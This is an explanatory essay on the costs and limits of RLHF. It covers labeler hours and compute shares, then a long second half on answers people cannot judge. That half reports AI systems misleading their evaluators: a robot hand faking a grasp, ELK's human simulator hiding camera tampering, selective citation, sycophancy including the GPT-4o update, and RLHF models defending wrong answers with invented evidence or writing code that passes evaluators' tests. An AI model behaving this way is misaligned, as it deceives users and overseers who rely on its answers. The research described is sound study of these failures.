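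| Nakano and colleagues, WebGPT | about 6,000 | about 21,500 | — | 175 billion | — |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | about 13,000 | about 33,000 rankings | about 40 | 175 billion | 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days |
| Bai and colleagues | none | about 44,000 per preference model in one test | about 20 produced 80% of the data | 52 billion | — |

The comparison counts are not directly equivalent, because one ranking yields many pairs. The 33,207 rankings used to train InstructGPT's preference model contain between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. InstructGPT's third dataset, about 31,000 customer prompts for PPO, needed no labels.

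The 13,000 InstructGPT demonstrations took less writing than 13,000 separate items would have. Labelers wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and Ouyang and colleagues turned each such instruction into several training items by having the model supply a different example each time.

The number of comparisons a project needed also depended on the task. For cheerful or descriptive stories, Ziegler and colleagues got about the same results from 5,000 comparisons as from 20,000. For summaries, ROUGE scores generally rose with up to 60,000 comparisons, but people preferred the Reddit summaries from the model trained on 60,000 to those from the model trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The researchers suspected that this result was due to noise. Training runs varied considerably, and repeating one with human labelers was expensive.

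### Judgements that trained nothing

Developers also used much of the labelers' data only for testing. Ouyang and colleagues held back 17,887 rankings, about 35% of the total, to check their preference model. Nakano and colleagues trained on about 16,000 of their comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

Ziegler and colleagues reported 11 pairwise comparisons of finished summarising systems on each of two datasets. Each comparison used 1,024 texts, and three people judged each text. That makes about 67,600 judgements, more than the 60,000 used to train any one policy.

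To evaluate summaries of whole books, OpenAI had two labelers read and summarize each of 40 recent books. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour. The labelers therefore spent more than 1,000 hours in total before they could rate the models' summaries.

### Hours and wages

Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Each thousand hours allows a little under a minute per comparison, so 3,000 hours, for example, would allow almost three minutes. In that time a labeler had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, read a post of up to 512 tokens and choose between the summaries.

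*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* reports that a labeler needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage of about 600 tokens, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Including reading time, a demonstration took 6.5 minutes and a single comparison 4 minutes. Labelers usually made three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time. In practice, each comparison then took 1.8 minutes.

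Summarising longer stretches of a book took more time, at 10 to 15 minutes for one demonstration or a set of three comparisons. The project needed somewhere between about 3,000 and 25,000 hours of labour. The lower figure assumes that all 100,000 labels were quick comparisons of short passages, and the higher one assumes that they were all demonstrations taking 15 minutes each.

Both of OpenAI's summarising teams paid an hourly wage but did not give the rate in their descriptions of the work, so outsiders can't calculate the labour cost from the hours. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, 17 agreed that they were paid fairly and two were neutral. The survey was voluntary and did not record what they earned.

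Stiennon and colleagues also spent a great deal of their own time closely supervising their labelers. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team to about 40 people partly because a small group working full time is easier to stay in close contact with. A larger group might have represented users better but would have needed more supervision.

These costs explain why most comparisons had only one labeler. With three labelers per pair, Stiennon and colleagues would have needed about 194,000 judgements for the same dataset, or could have covered only about 21,600 pairs with the same number of judgements. At their measured gain of 1.1 percentage points per doubling of the data, the smaller dataset would have lowered the preference model's accuracy by about 1.7 points, unless more reliable labels made up for the loss, which the team did not test. Ouyang and colleagues also gave cost as their reason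 for using one labeler, and acknowledged that several labels per comparison would have helped them find cases where people disagree.

Developers could stretch a small paid dataset with preference model pre-training on public votes, or by reusing comparisons that another team had published.

### An equal budget of demonstrations

Instead of paying people to compare outputs, developers could pay the same people to write excellent demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this baseline too expensive.

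The 2020 results can't separate the benefit of RLHF from the benefit of thousands of hours of careful human work, because only the RLHF policies learned from that work. A supervised model trained on 65,000 professionally written summaries might have closed some or all of the gap.

InstructGPT's policy drew on 33,000 rankings as well as the 13,000 demonstrations, while the supervised model trained only on the demonstrations. The researchers showed that adding rankings and reinforcement learning improved the assistant, but here too, the same labour might have achieved as much if labelers had spent it on more demonstrations.

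The book project ran part of the missing test. The same trained labelers wrote demonstrations and made comparisons for short passages. The researchers trained 6-billion-parameter supervised models on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. For each of the two models with fewer demonstrations, they then collected about as many comparisons as it had demonstrations and ran one round of reinforcement learning.

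The timings above show how much labour each approach needed:

| Training data | Approximate labour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,080 hours | about equal to the next row |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 690 hours | about equal to the row above |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,170 hours | clearly worse than the next row |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,380 hours | clearly better than the row above |

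In both cases, the policy trained with comparisons used about 36% less human time. Each additional demonstration helped less, so the advantage of comparisons grew once the model had seen many examples, even though a comparison contains at most one bit of information, the choice between two answers, while a written summary may contain thousands.

This is good evidence that comparisons can be a better use of labour than demonstrations, and it is stronger than the 2020 result because the demonstrations came from trained labelers. But the experiment covers only one task and one model size. All the policies also started from thousands of demonstrations, so the result supports using comparisons in addition to demonstrations, not instead of them.

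People preferred the answers of WebGPT's best system to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues argued that this suggests human feedback was essential, since imitation alone would not normally do better than the people it imitates. However, the system used more than twice as many comparisons as demonstrations and chose each answer from 64 attempts, so the result doesn't show which kind of data was worth more per hour.

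No one had yet tested the advantage of comparisons over written answers for a general assistant. The labour needed to write a good answer varies much more across customers' requests than across passages from novels, and the advantage of comparisons probably varies with it.

### Computing time for a summariser

Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. A GPU-day is one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that trains most neural networks, running for a day. The run would take five days on 64 GPUs.

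The run took 320 GPU-days for a million episodes, or about 28 GPU-seconds per episode. That time covered writing one summary of at most about 50 tokens, scoring it and using it in the training updates.

These 320 GPU-days cover one reinforcement learning run. The researchers listed six PPO policies in their paper, five of them with 1.3 billion parameters. They also tried at least seven learning rates for each supervised and preference model, and several random seeds for the preference models.

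In the reviews NeurIPS published for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), one reviewer called the system "unattainable to many researchers" and pointed out that the team had presumably run the process many times during development. The reviewer accepted this as a fact of life in research on large pretrained models and did not hold it against the paper.

### InstructGPT's share of GPT-3's compute

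Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU-day measures only time, so the amount of arithmetic in it depends on the chip and on how efficiently the program uses it.

Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9, and training the largest PPO-ptx policy, the standard InstructGPT, took 60. The shares are

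4.9 / 3,640 ≈ 0.13%

60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went to the extra pretraining text that PPO-ptx uses to protect the model's other abilities. InstructGPT trained on eight pretraining examples for each of its 256,000 episodes, or about 2 million examples. If each one filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, the total was roughly 4.2 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the pretraining text would have required about 51 petaflop/s-days, leaving about 9 for the reinforcement learning. This rough estimate suggests that reducing the alignment tax took more computing than the reinforcement learning itself.

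The published shares leave out several costs:

- They cover single training runs. Ouyang and colleagues tried five learning rates for the largest supervised model, and the runs that led nowhere also used computing time.
- They don't include the labelers' wages or the salaries of the research team. The InstructGPT paper has 20 authors.
- They count arithmetic but not memory. PPO keeps four models in memory at once, so a developer needs enough GPUs to hold them all, even for a short run.

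Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and all training runs, including experimental ones, together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3. They gave no figure for this fraction, so readers can check the computing share of the final runs but not the total cost.

### Expensive or cheap

Researchers reached apparently opposite conclusions about cost. Stiennon and colleagues listed the time and expense of producing their models as a limitation, and said their data collection was expensive compared with earlier work. Ziegler and colleagues had also struggled with the complexity of their online system. But Ouyang and colleagues called the cost of making a model better aligned "modest relative to pretraining".

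Whether RLHF seems expensive depends on what it is compared with. Earlier work on summarising mostly trained models on existing summaries, which cost researchers almost nothing to collect, so thousands of hours of paid labour seems expensive by comparison. Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with pretraining one of the largest language models of the time, which cost far more.

According to the InstructGPT paper, training the PPO-ptx policy took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, which is the relevant comparison for a team deciding whether to add reinforcement learning to a model it has already pretrained. It took only about a sixtieth as much as pretraining, which is the relevant comparison for a company deciding whether to improve its current model or pretrain a larger one.

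The argument for RLHF was strong for that company because labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters, and a smaller model needs much less computing per answer. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' mix of tasks. A larger model might still be the better investment for tasks that need knowledge or reasoning the small model lacks.

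The 1.6% share also depends on the size of the model. Stiennon and colleagues pretrained their models on 200 to 300 billion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took 93 to 140 petaflop/s-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Assuming each GPU averaged 30 trillion operations per second, their 320 GPU-days come to about 10 petaflop/s-days, or 7% to 10% of pretraining. They ran about four times as many episodes as were used to train InstructGPT, on a model whose pretraining had taken far less compute.

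The cost also limited what researchers could learn from experiments. The book project's last 175-billion-parameter policy was noticeably worse than the one before it, and the team could not explain why. One possible reason they gave for their disappointing results was that the computing cost had kept them from tuning their largest models much.

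## Answers that people cannot judge

RLHF trains a policy to write the answers that labelers would choose. This works well as long as labelers can recognise the better answer. When they can't, the policy may get higher scores by becoming more convincing instead of more correct. Several researchers who developed the method considered this its most serious limitation for later, more capable systems.

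In an early case from the 2017 experiments with simulated robots, people judged videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a later list of criticisms, cites this case to argue that the method rewards whatever makes people approve, even if it deceives them.

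### When the preference model is right about people

This problem would remain even if the preference model predicted people's choices perfectly, so it differs from over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the model's errors.

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take full doses of two cold remedies together. Both contain paracetamol, and the combined dose would exceed the daily limit. Labelers compare an answer that warns the user with one that explains, fluently but wrongly, why the combination is safe. The labelers are not pharmacists, and 70% of them choose the wrong answer. A preference model with unlimited data learns this percentage exactly and scores the wrong answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of giving the wrong answer rather than the correct one are more than 20 million times those of the reference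 model.

When people prefer worse answers because they cannot judge them, the usual checks and fixes for over-optimisation fail. A second preference model, trained on other labelers' choices, would agree with the first. Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of the policy would report an improvement, and new comparisons would contain the same mistake. Only someone who knew enough about the subject to judge the answers would notice that the assistant had become worse.

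Labelers who are consistently wrong train the policy to be wrong too, which does more damage than being unable to tell two answers apart. Anthropic's crowdworkers hardly distinguished its two largest models, so their judgments may have given the policy little to learn from.

### Warnings from 2020 and 2021

Stiennon and colleagues worked on summaries partly because of this concern. An invented fact in a summary of a news article does little harm, and a reader can find it by opening the article. They expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, which they noted makes it especially hard to tell whether a system is doing what its designers intended. One approach they suggested was to train other models to help people judge.

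In March 2021, researchers at DeepMind examined how systems that act only by writing text could mislead people. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapted a definition of deception from research on animal signals. By their definition, a system deceives a person when three conditions hold:

- The person registers something from the system, which can include its silence.
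- The person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if a certain claim were true.
- The claim is false.

A system benefits, in this sense, if the response lowers its loss or raises its reward. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, which would be hard to establish for a language model. A false statement counts as deception if training rewards it, even if it is a white lie that helps the person, and as an error otherwise. The wrong answer about cold remedies counts as deception because a labeler reads that the combination is safe and chooses the answer, which leads to a higher reward.

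Kenton and colleagues defined manipulation similarly. The person's response again benefits the system, but it happens because the system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, produced a faulty mental state or put the person under pressure. Their examples include flattery, guilt and making people doubt their own judgement. They admitted that the definition is broad enough to cover a graphic warning about smoking, but preferred to know about all such cases.

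Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried about feedback tampering, where a system manipulates people into giving it better feedback. Learning from human preferences could discourage manipulative language, but only if the judges can resist it. They suggested that the judge should perhaps be someone other than the person talking to the system. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged conversations they were having themselves, while OpenAI's labelers mostly judged responses to customers' prompts. A separate judge may be less open to flattery, but would be just as likely to accept the wrong answer about paracetamol.

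Also in March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked how people could train a model that has more knowledge than they do. Her main example in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) is health advice. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments, so it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue a prompt as a random internet user might. Labelers with less medical knowledge than the model can't easily train it to give its best advice, or even check whether it is doing so.

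Cotra proposed experiments that she called "sandwiching", because the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. For example, expert programmers first train a coding model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Researchers then look for a way for non-programmers to train an equally good model. The non-programmers can use aids such as explanations written by other models, but no data from the experts. Comparing their model with the experts' model shows how much the non-programmers are missing, which developers can't find out when nobody can judge the answers.

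By this standard, the work on Reddit summaries had solved only the easier part of the problem. The policies wrote better summaries than the Reddit users had, but labelers could still read a post and judge its summary. Cotra argued that nobody had yet published work in which a model exceeded its trainers' ability to evaluate it.

Readers of Cotra's essay questioned whether such experiments would succeed. One commented that the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good", and Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Another compared the non-experts to a business owner who knows what a contract is for but can't assess its legal wording, and so hires a lawyer who understands the wording but not the purpose. The commenter didn't think people had found a good solution to this problem, despite having dealt with it for centuries.

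### What the model has learned and what people believe

The most detailed argument of the period came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, was now working. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, December 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system operates many devices to protect a diamond.

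The system's prediction model takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system chooses the actions that should lead to a video people like. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. If both lead to the same video, people approve of both.

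The prediction model must contain some information about the tampering, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Researchers could therefore add a second output, called the reporter, that uses this information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

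Christiano, Cotra and Xu described two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the prediction model's information about the vault into an answer. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree in simple cases, but when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

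Training reduces the reporter's disagreement with the human labels, so mistakes in those labels push it towards the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 980 right, while the prediction model has the correct information in all 1,000. The direct translator disagrees with the 20 wrong labels, but a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels.

Even if people label all 1,000 cases correctly, both reporters match every label, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. The reporters would answer differently in a case where the video misleads people, but that would help only if someone could supply the correct label. Christiano, Cotra and Xu concentrated on the version of the problem without labeling errors because they thought developers might find ways to remove most of them.

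They then tried to repair the training, and looked for a counterexample to each attempt:

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would now make mistakes. But if the operator could have exploited any of 100 flaws in the camera's software, the reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all 100. It would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that no person could understand.
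- AI assistants could help people investigate each case. Developers can afford only a limited amount of such help, however, and the prediction model might still contain facts that the assisted people don't discover.
- Developers could favour simpler reporters, since simulating a person seems complicated. But if the prediction model represents the world in a very different way from people, translating its information could be more complicated still.

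The whole argument is about the worst case. The researchers rejected a training method if they could find one consistent counterexample, however unlikely. They set this standard because they feared that methods suited to systems of human ability might fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving too little time to develop new ones. To make the argument precise, they assumed that both the model and people reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts depend on one another, though they acknowledged that real models are messier.

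ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas, acknowledged that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". The argument therefore shows that training on human judgements can produce a model that gives the answers people would believe, but not how often it does. In an assistant, the equivalent of the human simulator would give a popular but mistaken answer even when its parameters contain the information for a better one. ARC suspected that better data alone would not solve the problem, and that a solution would have to use the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

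### Judging a book by its parts

OpenAI tried to make summaries of whole books easier to judge. A labeler needs many hours to read a book, so the procedure in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* divides the task into parts that a labeler can judge in minutes. The researchers estimated that collecting data on whole books directly would cost more than 50 times as much per item.

A fixed program cuts the book into passages, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins several summaries, and the model summarizes the result. This repeats until one summary covers the whole book. A novel of 100,000 words contains about 220 passages of 600 tokens. If each later step combines about 12 summaries, the 220 become about 18, then two, then one. The same model writes every summary, and it also receives earlier summaries from the same level as background.

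Labelers judge a summary only against the text the model was given. At the upper levels that text is other summaries, so labelers never need to read the book. The researchers collected demonstrations and comparisons for these tasks and trained the model in the usual way. They started with the first passages of each book and moved to higher levels once the early summaries looked reasonable. People can also trace a suspicious statement in the final summary back through the levels to the original passage.

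The 40 test books were the most popular of 2020 on the reading site Goodreads, and none were in the model's training data. The labelers who rated the summaries had read the books, so they could catch mistakes that the training labelers could not. Over 5% of the summaries from the best 175-billion-parameter model scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5, scores that some human-written summaries also received. On average, however, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. They contained many of the important events but often read like a list.

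The ratings for whole books were also significantly lower than those for any of the separate steps. The researchers attributed this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. A summary can be faithful to the text the model received and still be wrong about the book if an earlier summary was wrong.

Dividing the task itself causes some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. A labeler who had read only that passage might have accepted the summary. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only at the end, after the first summary has left it out. A growing resentment may appear in dozens of small remarks, none important enough to include in a chapter summary.

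The method let people train a model on a task that would have cost too much to judge directly. But it replaced one judgment about the whole summary with many smaller ones, and good results on those did not guarantee a good summary. The researchers left open which other tasks people can divide this way. Books were also a favourable case, because a person with enough time could still read one and check the summary.

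### Answers with quoted sources

A labeler who reads a factual answer may not know enough to judge it, and independent research takes time and often expertise. Nakano and colleagues therefore had their model, WebGPT, collect evidence as it browsed. Each time the model issued a quote command, the system stored the passage with the page's title and address. The model then wrote an answer from these passages, and labelers checked how well the sources supported it. This is easier to judge than whether the answer is true, and the researchers expected labelers to agree on it more often.

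The WebGPT researchers took most of their questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". To compare WebGPT's answers with the forum's highest-voted ones, they removed the citations from WebGPT's answers and hired new contractors, whom they gave only minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the best WebGPT system's answers 69% of the time. The researchers considered this test less meaningful than their comparison with human demonstrators, partly because facts are hard to assess in answers without sources.

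TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, tests accuracy more directly. The best WebGPT model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people. But WebGPT sometimes relied on unreliable pages, and one of its answers said that a person can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

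Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT also invented fewer facts than GPT-3. They did not test this directly because labelers found it hard to spot subtle inventions, the same problem that WebGPT's sources were meant to correct. Its remaining errors were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, which are harder to notice than wild inventions.

The sources also created a new problem, because training rewards the model for quoting passages that labelers find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. If nine studies of a treatment find no benefit and one finds a large benefit, an answer can quote only the favorable study, and a labeler who checks the quotation against its source will find nothing wrong. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this problem, since WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question. They expected it to get worse with more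 capable models and more subjective questions.

The WebGPT paper notes that a model with more control over its sources, such as one that could fill in web forms, might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the policy ever came across it. The paper describes the risk from WebGPT itself as very low, because the model could only search and follow existing links. A more immediate concern was that citations make an answer look authoritative, so users might rely on it too much.

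Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim. In the cases above, a second model could quote the nine other studies. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that debate also rewards models for being convincing, and a simple lie may convince people more easily than a complicated truth. They still thought it was probably better to have models that can debate than not.

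### The case for starting with RLHF

Most of the failures researchers reported in early RLHF projects were easy to see. Anyone could tell that a summary ending in "pls halp" was bad, or that an assistant should question the claim that people need to eat socks after meditating. Developers could reasonably work on these faults first.

The proposed methods for stronger oversight also need something like RLHF. In the book project, the model's summaries of short passages helped people judge summaries of longer sections, but the researchers still trained the model at each step on people's comparisons. Debate needs a judge whose decisions are used to train the debaters. A laboratory that can't train a model on simple human judgements is unlikely to succeed with these more complicated methods.

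In 2023 Christiano used a similar argument to defend his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He wrote that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model to take the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and thought they might prove totally unworkable, partly because consequences are hard to evaluate and partly because a system might behave well during training and then cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He saw a working version of the simple method as a starting point for studying these difficulties, but did not think every improvement to RLHF was progress on alignment or even beneficial overall.

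Cotra also thought that researchers would learn most by practising on real models. She was very uncertain whether this would help with a system that only pretends to cooperate. But she expected milder versions of such behaviour to appear first, when researchers could still study them safely.

This defence depends on people noticing failures before they become dangerous. The failures reported in the early projects give it limited support, because labelers can only reject the faults they notice. If a model had also learned to make convincing mistakes, the published lists of faults would look much the same. To find such mistakes, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the labelers do not.

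### Flattery and misled evaluators

Later researchers used sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a convenient test case. They can ask a model the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and see whether the answer changes.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, October 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. In the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response a worker had chosen. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

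This is close to what the 2021 warnings predicted, because the preference models had learned a bias that was present in people's choices. But Sharma and colleagues found that models were already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed too.

Users' approval can have the same effect as labelers' choices. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users, but none of the tests used to approve releases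 measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update.

The GPT-4o episode partly supports the defence of RLHF, since people noticed the flattery within days and OpenAI could reverse it. It also shows that approval ratings can miss a fault that many people find obvious once they look at the conversations as a whole.

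Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested RLHF on answers that are hard to judge in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published in September 2024. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct, then compared these judgements with the known answers. After ordinary RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than before, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

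The researchers had not trained the models to deceive anyone. On the reading questions, the models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, much as Nakano and colleagues had feared. On the programming problems, they learned to write incorrect programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests, and their code became harder to read. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more of these errors, but several minutes per answer is already more than labelers in the book project usually spent comparing two short summaries. Wen and colleagues also tested a technique that can detect models deliberately trained to deceive, but it did not work on models that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF.
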